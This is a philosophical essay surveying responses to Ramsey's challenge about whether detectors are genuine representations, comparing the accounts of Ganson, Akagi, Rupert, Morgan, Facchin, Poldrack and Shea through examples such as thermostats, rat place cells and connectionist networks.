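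Ganson begins with an argument of Dretske's. Some frogs are so poisonous that a predator can't learn from experience to leave them alone, so the avoidance has to evolve by natural selection. Suppose these predators become isolated in a place where the only brightly coloured frogs are harmless mimics. Bright colours no longer indicate poison there, but the predators still keep away. Since they would do the same with or without the information, Dretske concluded that the information is irrelevant to what they do. He thought learned avoidance was different, because a predator that has learned to avoid wasps will usually lose the habit if harmless lookalikes replace the wasps around it.

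Ganson replies that information explains why turning away is useful, even if it does not explain why the predator turns away. Suppose 90 of every 100 bright frogs are poisonous. A predator that avoids all of them is right 90 times and misses 10 meals. If the mimics multiply until only 20 in 100 are poisonous, it is right 20 times and misses 80 meals. The same colours still excite the same visual state, which still makes the predator turn away. Only the state's correlation with poison has changed, so that change explains the fall in success. Ganson regards such a result as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a state has the job of carrying information. He bases the test on one in Nicholas Shea's account of representation.

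Ganson requires that the biological success of the behaviour depend on the information the state carries, and he uses this condition to answer Ramsey's firing pin example. Some molluscs shut their shells when a shadow falls on them. The shadow is harmless, but it raises the probability that a predator is near. If the molluscs moved to waters without such predators, their light receptors would work as before, but every closure would be a false alarm. A firing pin, by contrast, only has to pass on the effect of the trigger, and the gun does what its makers designed it to do whether or not the pin's movement indicates anything about the surroundings.

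The condition also distinguishes between parts of a single organism. Plants have proteins that use light as fuel, others that use it to repair damaged DNA, and others that use it as a sign of the season. Flower growers exploit the last kind when they use artificial light to make plants flower out of season. The receptors respond to the light as usual, but the light no longer indicates the time of year. On Ganson's view, then, even plants use information, which someone who expects representations only in minds would count against it.

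The reflex that adjusts the pupil to light is harder to fit into Ganson's account. The pupil has to match the brightness at the eye, and that brightness also sets off the receptors, so they have no further condition to indicate. An experimenter therefore could not change the correlation while keeping the causal route the same, as happened when mimics changed the correlation with poison for the predators. Ganson recognises this difficulty but still thinks the receptors' signals have the job of carrying information, because reflexes generally have one part that sends a signal and another that acts on it, much as some animals give alarm calls and others respond. This is the least persuasive part of his case. A gun's trigger also sets off the pin, which sets off the cartridge, so the arrangement alone does not distinguish a signal from a relay.

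Automatic taps are a problem for Ganson's test. Morgan, setting out Ramsey's side, says that the infrared sensor in one has the same role as the handle on an ordinary tap, which is to turn on the water. Yet the sensor seems to pass the test. If the tap were under a tree and falling leaves set it off, most of the water would be wasted, although the sensor would work exactly as before. Ganson can exclude the tap because he makes his claim only about living things, whose sensory states natural selection recruited for the information they carry. But this excludes the tap because of its origin, not because it fails the test, and Ramsey's reply to Dretske was that being recruited for the information it carries does not show that a state has the job of informing.

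### The kind of system around the detector

Mikio Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* excludes guns by adding a requirement about the whole system. On this account, a state represents a condition if the condition regularly and reliably causes the state and the state is a functional part of a mechanism that produces an organism's behaviour. People see something as an organism, in Akagi's sense, when they attribute goals and behaviours to it and believe that the behaviours promote the goals and that internal mechanisms produce the behaviours. This is a way of viewing the thing, just as people can see the same ambiguous drawing as a duck or a rabbit.

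A frog easily qualifies, but a gun does not, because people don't normally see guns as having goals and behaviour of their own. Herbert, a robot that MIT researchers built to wander round their laboratory and collect drink cans, is a borderline case. It can look like a creature hunting for cans, even to someone who doesn't believe it is literally an organism. Akagi expects that the more willing people are to see Herbert this way, the more willing they will be to say that it represents the cans.

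On this account, the word "represents" is useful. Edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex consume glucose when they fire, and they also detect boundaries in the animal's surroundings. When we call them representations of edges, we are saying that detecting boundaries is what matters for explaining how the animal pursues its goals.

Akagi's account answers the charge that scientists who treat detectors as representations must also count smoke and rust as representations. But Akagi aims to describe when scientists use the word "representation", and the account leaves open whether the states they apply it to really are representations. It therefore defends scientists' practice without meeting Ramsey's original challenge. Akagi also worries that the account does little to constrain which goals and behaviours people attribute. People differ in how readily they attribute them, and scientists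 may sometimes do so when they shouldn't. Akagi hopes for more principled limits but doesn't supply them.

The paper mentions artificial networks only in passing, describing a connectionist network as a formal object that researchers presume to be analogous to a mechanism in a living thing, so what the condition implies for networks has to be inferred. If the analogy is the only reason for saying that the edge unit in an image classifier represents edges, the unit may just stand in for a part of an animal that represents them. A language model that holds conversations and carries out tasks is easier to see as having goals of its own. A researcher who sees it this way could say that its features represent, while one who sees only a program that predicts text could not, even if they agreed about every weight in the network. The condition would not resolve their disagreement, because they would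 still have to decide whether attributing goals to the model was justified.

Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, also looks at the surrounding system, but his condition depends on what cognitive science explains and how. He defends causal-informational theories, on which a state's content comes mainly from a causal pattern or law that connects it to what it represents. He proposes that a detector is a mental representation if

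1. it helps to explain intelligent behaviour as part of a cognitive architecture, the organised set of components that produce such behaviour,
2. it guides this behaviour partly through capacities that resemble representing, such as contributing especially to behaviour towards the thing it tracks, and
3. its role depends on forms of processing that are distinctive of cognition, and backpropagation is one of his examples.

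Rupert imagines a unit in someone's mind that covaries with the presence of an acquaintance, John. The unit helps to produce a greeting when John comes in, and helps the person to hand over something John asked to borrow earlier. If the person then says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom, the unit's activity explains why this behaviour resembles the earlier greetings. Rupert argues that taking the unit to represent "John or Tom" would be like fitting a statistical model too closely to a small data set, because it would account for the one mistake but would probably predict the person's later behaviour badly.

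He also denies that detectors in the brain simply trigger fixed responses. The activity of an edge-detecting cell in the visual cortex is one step in building a picture of the surroundings. It may help someone see a table, and she may then put a cup on the table or push the table against the door to keep out intruders. The cell contributes to either action by tracking an edge, but it does not determine what she does.

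One version of Ramsey's complaint is that these theories build content out of relations found throughout nature, so the content can't do anything distinctively representational. Rupert replies that the same reasoning would eliminate almost everything outside fundamental physics. Electrostatic forces operate everywhere and help explain how cells copy DNA into RNA, but nobody concludes that nucleic acids play no explanatory role of their own. Rupert reports that Ramsey, in conversation, prefers a different version, that covariation plays the same role inside a mind as outside it, which is to pass on an effect. Rupert answers that a thermostat's parts don't meet his three conditions, because they don't help produce intelligent behaviour through cognitive processing.

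This excludes the thermostat, but it may not exclude relays inside an intelligent system. Suppose backpropagation creates a unit in a large network that becomes active whenever a certain word occurs in the input and directly strengthens one output. The unit belongs to a system that behaves intelligently, got its role through a process on Rupert's list, and contributes specifically to the network's response to the word it tracks. It therefore seems to meet all three conditions, but Ramsey could still say that it just connects a cause to an effect. The visual cell is a more convincing case because its activity combines with that of many other cells and can lead to very different actions, but none of the conditions explicitly requires this.

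The philosophers Dan Hutto and Erik Myin object to causal-informational theories for partly different reasons. They deny that bits of the world indicate other bits, which would deprive these theories of their starting point. Rupert replies that scientists are free to define indication mathematically, as Dretske did, and that the definition should be judged by how well the resulting models account for behaviour. Hutto and Myin also hold that content must include more than the thing it is about. For example, someone who doesn't know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus might refuse to go out at dawn to see Hesperus but gladly go to see Phosphorus. Rupert, following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, explains this through the vehicles of content, which here are the person's internal symbols. On his account, the person has two symbols for Venus, one linked to the idea of appearing in the evening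 and the other to the idea of appearing in the morning, and these links produce the behaviour without any extra kind of content.

Rupert thinks these disagreements rest on another one, about scientific terms. In his view, the critics hold "representation" too strictly to its everyday meaning, when scientific terms often change as theories develop. He accepts that a scientist can't call just anything a mental representation, and asks that the state have some significant number of the features people ordinarily associate with representing, such as tracking things and being able to get them wrong. This partly answers Ramsey's worry that people who use the word technically still draw its usual inferences without justifying them, since the John unit is supposed to justify talk of error.

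Rupert sets out only to remove objections in principle. He does not try to show that human minds contain mental representations, and he takes no position on whether detectors outside minds represent. He does not apply his conditions to language models, but two of them seem easy for such models to meet. Language use comes first in his list of the behaviour that cognitive science aims to explain, and backpropagation is central to how engineers train the models. Whether a particular feature meets the remaining condition depends on what the model does with it, which has to be tested by experiment.

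## Morgan's argument that detectors and internal models are one kind

Sprevak, Ganson and Rupert each look for something that a detector needs, beyond detecting, to count as a representation. Morgan questions the contrast between detectors and internal models that makes this search seem necessary. Ramsey accepts internal models, such as the groove in his toy car, as representations and rejects detectors, such as the rods, so his case needs a real difference between the two. Morgan argues that there is none, because once both are defined precisely, anything that meets one definition also meets the other.

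### Functioning homomorphisms

Ramsey says that a structural representation shares a structure with what it stands for, and Morgan starts by asking what this means. Ramsey appeals to the mathematical notion of isomorphism, a one-to-one pairing of the elements of two systems that preserves the relations among them. For example, each point on a perfect map pairs with a place, and two points lie close together when the places do. This differs from ordinary likeness, which can't be what is meant, since a mental image of an orange isn't orange. But the philosopher Nelson Goodman had argued in 1968 that resemblance and representation have different logical properties. If a map resembles a city, the city also resembles the map, and each resembles itself, but the city doesn't represent the map and the map doesn't represent itself.

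Some philosophers therefore turned to homomorphisms, which are looser. A homomorphism also preserves relations, but it may pair several elements of one system with a single element of the other. If the needle of a car's fuel gauge turns 1.8 degrees for every litre in the tank, 20 litres puts it at 36 degrees and 30 litres puts it at 54. A fuller tank always gives a higher reading, so the pairing of fuel levels with angles preserves their order. If the needle moved only in steps of 18 degrees, a range of levels would share each angle. The pairing would no longer be one-to-one, but a fuller tank would still never give a lower reading than an emptier one, and that is enough for a homomorphism.

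A homomorphism can run in one direction only, so it escapes part of Goodman's objection. But everything is still homomorphic with itself, and homomorphisms are extremely common. A map of the New York subway may match the pattern of connections among some neurons in its reader's brain, but it doesn't represent those neurons. People's intentions determine what a subway map represents. Ramsey suggests that, for a map inside a rat's head, this is determined by the ability a psychologist is trying to explain. Morgan objects that rats' internal maps would then not have been about anything definite until scientists studied the rats.

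He finds a better answer in the work of the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, who holds that a system A represents a system B if it is a "functioning homomorphism" of B. This requires that

1. A is homomorphic with B,
2. causal relations between the two produce and sustain the homomorphism, so that variations in B influence variations in A, and
3. A connects with the systems that control movement, so that it can guide the animal's behaviour towards B in ways that reflect B's importance to it.

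The causal and use conditions exclude the subway map's match with the neurons. They also prevent things from representing themselves, and they give representation a direction, since a rat's map responds to the layout of its maze but not vice versa.

Morgan's argument then runs as follows.

1. If any account of structural representation works, the most plausible candidate is Gallistel's.
2. A state that reliably covaries with a condition is homomorphic with it.
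3. Gallistel's other two conditions are essentially the ones that Dretske places on detectors.
4. So whatever is a structural representation is a detector in Dretske's sense, and the reverse.

Ramsey can hardly dispute the first premise, because he cites Gallistel's theory as one that posits structural representations. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends mainly on the other two premises.

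### Fuel gauges and oil lights

Morgan begins his defence of the second premise with detectors whose state varies by degree. The metal strip in a thermostat changes shape in proportion to room temperature, and the activity of a fruit fly's heat-sensing neurons also varies with temperature. Relations among the strip's states therefore match relations among temperatures, just as with the fuel gauge. Morgan thinks anyone who denies this must also deny that thermometers are measuring instruments, since the standard theory of measurement presupposes a homomorphism from what is measured into the instrument. Gallistel himself says he uses "representation" in that theory's sense.

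Detectors that are simply on or off are harder to fit into Morgan's argument. Scientists have traditionally understood edge detectors this way, but Morgan notes that this reading is now controversial. On a view that has gained ground in computational neuroscience, such cells signal how far incoming information departs from the brain's prediction, which is a matter of degree. But his main answer applies even if the traditional reading is right. The oil light on a car's dashboard has only two states, yet it still preserves an order. If it comes on when the oil pressure drops below 1 bar, and "off" counts as the higher state, then a higher pressure never goes with a lower state. The light is on at 0.5 bar and off at both 2 and 3 bar. Morgan concludes that the oil light measures as truly as the fuel gauge but makes fewer distinctions, and that the number of distinctions affects how much a thing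 can represent, not whether it represents.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Two ranges of pressure can be paired with two states of a light in only two ways, and both preserve the order if one is free to choose which state counts as higher. By contrast, ten dots on a sheet of paper can be paired with ten towns in 3,628,800 ways, almost all of which would send a traveller the wrong way. A critic can therefore grant that the oil light satisfies the definition but reply that, with only two states, mirroring the structure of the pressure requires nothing beyond covarying with it. Morgan accepts that some functioning homomorphisms are far simpler than others, but he compares this to baldness, which also comes in degrees, and sees no reason to think that representation begins at some point along the scale.

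The third premise says that Dretske and Gallistel ask for the same things apart from the homomorphism.

| | Gallistel | Dretske |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the world | Variations in B influence variations in A | The condition is at least part of what causes the state |
| Use | A guides behaviour towards B | The state controls movements whose success depends on the condition |
| Structure | A is homomorphic with B | No explicit demand, but covariation supplies it if Morgan is right |

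Dretske also requires that learning or evolution recruited the state, whereas Gallistel's three conditions don't mention history. A state that came to guide behaviour by luck might therefore meet Gallistel's conditions but fail Dretske's. This difference is small and doesn't help Ramsey, who never claimed that the difference between models and detectors lies in their history.

If the premises hold, Ramsey's shade tree example is a problem for his own view. The length of the tree's shadow is homomorphic with the height of the sun, and causal relations sustain this homomorphism. The householder exploits it, but only to keep cool. So if the example counts against Dretske, it should also count against structural representations. Ramsey could answer that she doesn't use the shadow to guide her behaviour towards the sun, but Dretske can give the same answer.

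Ramsey also separates detectors from internal models by whether they need a reader. He thinks that oil lights represent only because people read them and are otherwise ordinary causes, whereas even a mindless system can exploit a match in structure. Morgan replies that this assumes the distinction at issue. On his view, a system can exploit a resemblance without a reader because a mechanism can resemble something in how it works, not only in how it looks. He takes an example from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who pointed out that Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys and levers, looked nothing like a tide but worked like one in certain respects. A simple resemblance of this kind doesn't need a reader any more than a complex one does. Morgan says there is no deep mystery about how a fly exploits the match between its heat-sensing neurons and the temperature.

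### Clocks in cavefish and plants

Morgan uses circadian clocks to test whether the two accounts agree about real cases. Almost all organisms have these clocks, which are biochemical mechanisms that cycle about every 24 hours. The stages of the cycle match the times of day, daylight sustains the match, and animals depend on it to act at the right time. Gallistel called the circadian clock perhaps the simplest well-documented example of a functioning homomorphism, and Dretske also counted it as a representation by his standards.

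Both accounts also imply that the internal clock of Somalian cavefish is not a representation. These fish have evolved without sunlight for millions of years and retain the remnant of a clock with a period of 47 hours. It helps to regulate their metabolism, but it doesn't respond to anything outside the fish that it guides behaviour towards, so it fails Gallistel's second and third conditions as well as Dretske's. Morgan takes the case to show that a theory of structural representation needs a causal condition like Dretske's as much as a theory of detectors needs homomorphism. The cavefish support only the claim about structural representation, because their clock fails for lack of a link to the world, which both accounts require. Separating the accounts would take a state that tracks a condition but mirrors none of its structure, and Morgan rules out such states with his second premise,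 not with evidence from clocks.

Defenders of internal models may still feel that Morgan has missed their point. When Craik wrote about small-scale models in the head, he meant models on which a creature could try out actions before taking them. The philosopher Andy Clark similarly lists tasks that seem to need inner stand-ins, such as counting the windows of one's New York apartment while on holiday in Rome, where the windows can't trigger anything. These examples suggest that a structural representation is a functioning homomorphism that a system can also use offline, when the thing it stands for is absent, and that detectors lack this capacity.

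Morgan has three objections. First, Ramsey and Gallistel don't require offline use, and the groove in Ramsey's car would fail the test because it works only while the car is moving along the track. Second, detectors don't depend on an outside stimulus as strictly as the proposal assumes, since cells in the early visual cortex seem to become active when people merely imagine a scene. Third, the circadian clocks of some plants guide behaviour in the absence of what they track. *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves overnight to face the place where the sun will rise, and its clock can keep this up for several days without sunlight. *Arabidopsis* plants use their clocks to prepare a chemical defence against insects overnight, also without light. These clocks meet Gallistel's conditions, yet hardly anyone thinks that *Lavatera* remembers or plans.

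A critic may say that turning towards an expected sunrise isn't offline use in the relevant sense, since the plant can't use its clock to compare possible mornings. Morgan expects and welcomes this objection. If words like "offline" and "anticipation" apply to plants, then we still need a theory of what more mental representations involve, and he leaves that task for later work.

Morgan concludes that Ramsey's contrast between models and detectors fails, so Ramsey has lost his reason for accepting models and rejecting detectors. Morgan also concludes that neither notion captures what is distinctive of mental representation, even with offline use added, and thinks this explains why Ramsey's contrast looked convincing. When Ramsey judges detectors, he asks whether the system does something like learning or drawing inferences from them, a standard that the groove fails as well. When he judges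 the groove, he says that standing in for the track doesn't depend on any inference or learning, and detectors also pass by that standard.

### Can the distinction survive?

In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) reply directly to Morgan's first conclusion. They can accept that detectors are homomorphic with what they detect, because on their view something is a structural representation only if the similarity itself helps to cause the system's success.

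They make this precise with the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation. On this theory, X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, an intervention that changed only X, and affected Y only through X, would change Y. Here X is the degree of structural similarity between the internal state and its target, and Y is how well the system performs the task for which it uses the state. More similarity need not always help, because a map that reproduced every detail of a territory would be too cumbersome to use. But within some range, changing the similarity should change success in the same direction.

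Their example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that contains place cells, each of which fires most when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for nearby places tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing resembles the distances in the maze. Suppose an experimenter could change only which cells tend to fire together, so that the cell for the nest was linked with the cell for the far corner, while every cell still fired in its usual place. Each cell would be as good a detector as before, but a rat that relied on these links to choose a route would set off in the wrong direction.

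Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, uses a thermostat to set out Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's parallel argument about detectors. A thermostat's strip normally gets longer as the room gets warmer. If a strip were instead longest at 20 degrees, shorter at 22 and shortest at 18, the order of the lengths would no longer match the order of the temperatures. But the heating would work as well as before, provided each length still occurred at its own temperature and produced the right response. So the similarity between the two orders in an ordinary thermostat plays no part in making it work. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also argue that detectors only react to what happens around them, whereas systems with structural representations can start and control behaviour from within.

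The comparison between the rat and the thermostat is the best answer to Morgan. Homomorphisms are everywhere, as he says, but systems differ in kind in how they use them. Researchers can test for this difference by disturbing the relations among a set of states without changing what each state responds to. The oil light trivially fails such a test, because the only relation among its states is the difference between on and off.

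A difference between models and detectors does not by itself make detectors non-representational. Miłkowski makes this point himself in *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda*, a comment on a book by his co-author Gładziejewski. He argues that Gładziejewski should not claim that only structural representations are genuine, and that relying on Ramsey's classification led him astray. Artiga (2026) reports that philosophers remain divided. On liberal views, detectors can be genuine representations, but many philosophers set stricter criteria that only more sophisticated mechanisms meet.

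### Facchin's argument against both kinds

Facchin agrees with Morgan that detectors and structural representations do the same job, but he starts from the assumption that detectors fail Ramsey's challenge. He concludes that structural representations fail it too. To avoid attacking an easy target, he takes the most demanding account he knows, which Gładziejewski developed in earlier work. On this account, a system's internal state is a structural representation of a target if

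1. the state and the target are structurally similar,
2. the system exploits the similarity to guide its actions towards the target,
3. the state can do this while decoupled from the target, in the strongest case with no causal contact between the target and the whole system, and
4. the system can detect errors in the representation.

A street map meets all four. Its layout matches the city's, people choose routes by it, they can do so before they arrive, and they notice when it keeps getting them lost.

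Facchin argues for the first condition much as Morgan does. For the second, he answers the problem of the rearranged thermostat by appealing to order in time. Suppose a room warms from 18 to 20 to 22 degrees over an hour. The strip has to pass through the corresponding states in the same order and at the same intervals. If it went through them in another order, it would be in its 22-degree state while the room was at 20, and the heating would respond wrongly. So even a thermostat depends on one structural similarity, the match between the sequence of room temperatures and the sequence of strip states.

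He also argues that every detector must have this similarity. A state V indicates a condition T only if finding V makes T more probable, so that P(T|V) > P(T). If the sequence of a thermostat's states did not match the sequence of temperatures at all, any state could occur at any temperature. Finding the strip in a given state would then not change the probability of any temperature, so P(T|V) = P(T), and the strip would not be a detector.

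This proves that the similarity always accompanies detection, but Gładziejewski and Miłkowski ask whether changing the similarity alone would change the system's success. Any change to the order of the strip's states over time puts the strip in the wrong state for the temperature at some moment, and that mistake is enough to explain the thermostat's fault. Facchin answers that indication is a case of structural similarity, so the two can't be rival explanations. Even so, the structure of the rat's map can vary while its cells go on detecting correctly, and the thermostat has nothing comparable. Facchin's reply does more to show that detectors satisfy the wording of the second condition than to show that this difference is unreal.

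Facchin turns to robots for the remaining conditions. In the 1990s, Harvey and colleagues used simulated evolution to produce neural networks that controlled robots. One robot had to follow a moving target with its camera, and when no target was in view it turned on the spot until it found one. The signal to turn came from a touch-sensitive unit that fed its own noisy output back into itself. Facchin concludes that a detector can start behaviour towards an absent target without outside prompting. But the unit wasn't detecting anything at the time, and the target's position and movement didn't affect its activity. It supplied noise that set off a search, which is very different from using a map of a city before going there.

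A robot that Bovet built in the 2000s is a better example, because Facchin argues that its detectors meet all four conditions together. The robot had a small network with no hidden units for each sense and for the motors. In each network, one group of units registered the current input, another registered the input to be expected from the rest of the robot's activity, and a third responded to the difference between them. These differences drove the motors. The robot learned to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze from a cue it touched on the way, although the robot had no causal connection with the reward at the start. The units that respond to a mismatch arguably let the robot detect error. A defender of structural representations might accept that this robot has some, since it relies on learned relations among its states.

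To block that response, Facchin designs a device that he thinks obviously represents nothing. A smoke detector on a ceiling sounds an alarm during a fire, but the fire also produces heavy fumes that stay near the floor after it has gone out. An engineer puts a capacitor, a component that stores charge, between the detector's switch and the alarm. The longer the fire burns, the more fumes it produces and the more charge the capacitor stores, so the stored charge keeps the alarm ringing while the fumes linger. The charge indicates the fumes without any contact with them. Facchin then adds a timer and a heat sensor that shut off the alarm if the temperature doesn't rise to confirm the fire, so the system can correct its own errors. The capacitor now meets all four conditions, although it still works like a battery.

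It is less obvious than Facchin suggests that the capacitor represents nothing. Suppose fumes take twice as long to clear as the fire lasted, so that a 10-minute fire leaves fumes for 20 minutes. A capacitor that keeps the alarm on for twice the length of the fire will be right each time, and one that keeps it on for only the length of the fire will let it stop too early. To explain why only the first device protects people, we have to mention the match between how long the charge lasts and how long the fumes last, much as Ramsey has to mention the match between the groove and the track. Facchin can conclude that the groove represents nothing either. But someone who is convinced that the groove represents can just as well conclude that the capacitor does too, and the argument gives no independent reason to prefer either conclusion.

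Facchin limits his conclusion to structural representations. It does not cover the other kind that Ramsey accepted, representations of a computation's inputs and outputs. Facchin uses this limit to answer the worry that a test which every candidate fails must be a bad test.

Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez had already raised a different objection to structural representations in 2009. They imagined a map cut into squares and rearranged. A secret agent who knows the code can still navigate by it, so they argued that the success comes from the user's grasp of the map and not from a natural fit between map and land. This seems a weaker objection than Facchin's. A reader who knows the code restores the original relations, and these still have to match the land. Ramsey's car also has no user to understand its groove, and it would leave the road if someone cut the groove into pieces and shuffled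 them.

### Models inside connectionist networks

Even if Morgan is wrong and models differ in kind from detectors, Ramsey's verdict on connectionism would be mistaken if connectionist networks contained models as well as detectors. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez argue from cluster analysis that they do. In this method, researchers record the pattern of activity that each input produces across a network's hidden units, then group the patterns by how close together they lie. Suppose a network with two hidden units has learned to tell the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks. One mine might produce activations of 0.9 and 0.1, another mine 0.8 and 0.2, and a rock 0.2 and 0.9. The two mines' patterns lie about 0.14 apart, while the first mine's pattern lies about 1.06 from the rock's. The distances between patterns thus reflect similarities between the things themselves.

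Ramsey argues in his book's discussion of cluster analysis that clusters in the units' responses don't show that the units serve as representations unless one assumes this from the start. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez answer that he looks at units one at a time, but the relations among patterns are what matter, as in his own example of a family tree. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on such a tree, and it could work out family relations that were not in its training. Morgan adds that a model need not look like what it models, as long as it works the same way.

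Cluster analysis shows only that the structure is there. But the test that separates the rat from the thermostat applies here too. Suppose someone shuffled the hidden patterns among the training examples and adjusted the output connections so that every example still got the right answer. This would do no harm if the distances between patterns didn't matter, but the network would probably do badly on new echoes, because it classifies a new echo by where its pattern falls among the others. Success on new cases is therefore better evidence that a network uses its internal structure than the clusters are.

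Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, bases his reply to Ramsey on such generalisation. His example is a greyscale photograph of his cat in a hat, which has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades. Trying every shade of one pixel takes 256 samples, and trying every combination of two takes more than 65,000. The possible combinations for the whole photograph far outnumber the atoms in the universe. No system could learn what to do by trying each possible image and memorising the result, yet image-recognition networks with tens of millions of adjustable parameters label new photographs well. Poldrack argues that they can do this because their design suits the physical world, in which nearby points are related and complex things consist of simpler parts. He concludes that any system that behaves intelligently must contain states that reflect the structure of the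 world, and that these states meet Ramsey's job description.

The first half of this argument persuasively rules out the idea that a network could be a huge set of separate triggers, one for each input. But a chain of feature detectors also generalises, since an edge detector responds to edges in new pictures. Much of the fit that Poldrack describes also lies in the network's wiring, such as the rule that each early unit responds to a small patch of the image. Ramsey would call this tacit know-how, which he does not count as representation.

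Poldrack also argues that some states can work without their usual cause and that some can be wrong. When researchers stimulated the visual cortex of mice with light, the mice behaved as if they saw something that wasn't there. However, one would expect the same of a relay, since someone who pushes a gun's firing pin by hand can set off the cartridge without the trigger. Poldrack's example of error is a network that labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small for people to notice. He argues that this is plainly a mistake because we know that engineers trained the network to classify objects correctly. That gives a standard for the final label, but a hidden unit that helped produce the wrong label might have been a false report or just a step in a process that went wrong.

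The strongest example of a model in a network, which Morgan describes, comes from Oron Shagrir's 2012 work on how the brain keeps track of where the eyes are pointing. Activity circulates among the network's units and settles into one of a range of stable patterns. These patterns form a line, and the point where the activity settles corresponds to the current position of the eyes. Shagrir argues that the network's space of possible states mirrors the space of eye positions. If a signal for a movement of 5 degrees pushes the activity a fixed distance along the line, the order and spacing of the patterns matter. A network with the same patterns in a scrambled order would end up with the wrong position after the first movement, even if each pattern had originally matched the right one. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski ask for this kind of use, so the example would answer Ramsey even if Morgan were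 wrong about detectors.

Ramsey allowed for exceptions, citing Rick Grush's theory that the brain runs internal emulators of the body. Shagrir's eye-position network alone would be one more exception. But Morgan points out that it belongs to a large family of models that neuroscientists use for many psychological abilities, and that what Grush calls emulators are standard in research on movement. If so, Ramsey's claim that connectionist theories rarely posit models does not fit much of computational neuroscience, although it may still hold for the simple layered networks of the 1980s that he mostly discusses.

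## Shea's account: detectors represent when what they track explains success

Morgan denies that internal models and detectors are two kinds of thing. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, distinguishes using a correlation from using a structural match, but argues that a system can represent either way. On his account, a detector represents a condition if its correlation with that condition explains, in the right way, how the system succeeds at a task. Sprevak also appealed to success, and Shea defines what counts as success.

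Shea mainly asks what gives a representation its content, and he assumes that thinking consists of processing representations. His answer still bears on whether a detector represents at all, because on his account a state gets no content from correlations that don't explain any success. He restricts the account to states below the level of belief and conscious thought, such as those that guide a hand to a cup. He offers his conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a state that fails them might still represent in some other way.

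### What counts as success

A system needs a task before it can succeed or fail. Shea defines tasks through outcomes that he calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if

1. the system produces it robustly, in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant outside conditions, and
2. a process such as learning has stabilised it, or somebody designed the system to produce it.

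A process stabilises an outcome when the past effects of producing it help explain why the system still tends to produce it. Natural selection does this over generations, and learning from feedback does it within one life. Survival also does it within one life, since finding food today keeps an animal alive to look for food tomorrow.

Shea's example of robustness is a squirrel that raids nuts from a bird feeder on a pole. It crawls along a thin branch, struggles with the wind, recovers when it loses its balance, and gets past a collar meant to keep squirrels off. If it falls, it can try again from the ground. Getting the nuts is therefore a robust outcome. If earlier raids taught the squirrel to do this, or kept it alive, the outcome is also stabilised, which makes it a task function. A ball that constantly shook itself would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points,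 but it would shake in the same way whatever its surroundings, so Shea does not count this outcome as robust in his sense.

Stabilisation provides the standard for success. Shea imagines two monkeys that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. One grasps the grapes it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, neither is doing anything wrong. But once grasping grapes has fed the first monkey and shaped its habits, a miss counts as a failure. Shea accepts that neither monkey has any representations of this kind when it is created.

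### Which correlation counts

For Shea, a state has an exploitable correlation with a condition if the state raises or lowers the condition's probability for the same underlying reason throughout the situations in question. Suppose someone gets ill from meat of a certain shade of green and then avoids leaves of that shade. If the leaves are poisonous for an unrelated reason, she is right to avoid them only by luck, because the correlation she learned about in meat doesn't extend to leaves.

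Any state has many exploitable correlations. Shea picks out the ones that play an unmediated role in a causal explanation of how the system performs its task functions. For example, the firing of a frog's convexity detector correlates with both small dark things and nutritious flying things. If we explain the frog's evolutionary success by the correlation with small dark things, we have to add that such things are often food. The correlation with nutritious flying things explains that success without the extra fact, so it plays the unmediated role.

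Shea's simplest system is an imaginary device that moves along a line and stops at a power source. Suppose it is a cart and the source is at 50 centimetres. One internal state, r, correlates with the cart's position, and another, t, with the location of the source. The difference, t − r, sets the speed and direction of the wheels. At 20 centimetres the difference is 30 and the cart moves forward. If someone pushes it to 70, the difference becomes −20 and the cart reverses. In both cases it stops at 50. Learning can stabilise this outcome if t varies at random until the cart happens to recharge, and recharging then fixes the value of t.

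Now suppose a fault makes r too high by 10. The cart stops at 40 and runs out of power. Shea explains the successful trips by saying that r represented the cart's position correctly, and the failed trip by saying r misrepresented it. He thinks a theory of content has to account for this pattern, in which correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure.

### A network that sorts objects

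One of Shea's cases from cognitive science is ALCOVE, a neural network that the psychologist John Kruschke designed in 1992 to sort objects into categories. Its input nodes respond to features such as size and brightness, each node in its hidden layer responds most to one object, and its output nodes respond to categories. To give the network a clear task, Shea supposes that somebody has trained it to put objects of category A into box A and objects of category B into box B. Training replaces connection weights that lead to the wrong box and keeps those that lead to the right one, so sorting correctly becomes a task function.

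One hidden node responds most to one object in category A, which I will call object 1. When the node is active, each of the following becomes more likely. Shea lists them from the strongest correlation to the weakest, with the last two equal.

1. The input nodes are active in a certain pattern.
2. The object has the visual features characteristic of object 1.
3. The object is object 1.
4. The object has the visual features characteristic of category A.
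5. The object belongs to category A.
6. The network will put the object in box A.

Shea concludes that the hidden node represents object 1, even though the node correlates more strongly with two other things. He reasons that the network first registers features, then identifies the object, and then assigns it to a category. If we took the node to represent features or the category, our explanation would leave out the step of identifying the object.

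Shea also offers a fallible test for finding the right correlation. It considers how the system's success would change if a correlation became stronger or weaker while everything else stayed the same. The correlation that makes the most difference is a good candidate. The test works at ALCOVE's input and output layers, but at the hidden layer it can't settle whether a node represents an object or its category. If the network confuses one object in category A with another, it still chooses the right box, so success would improve equally whether the node tracked the object better or tracked the category better. Shea has to decide by judging which explanation gives more insight into how the network works. The node's content is therefore somewhat open to dispute, but it represents something on either reading.

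### Why the stronger correlation doesn't decide

An invented network shows more exactly how Shea's account determines what a unit represents. Suppose a fruit company trains a network with one hidden unit to sort photographed apples. Apples go left when the unit is on and right when it is off. Across 1,000 apples, half of them bruised and half of them from a hillside orchard, the unit's state matches bruising 95% of the time, meaning that it is on for a bruised apple or off for a sound one. It matches the orchard 90% of the time. The apples divide as follows.

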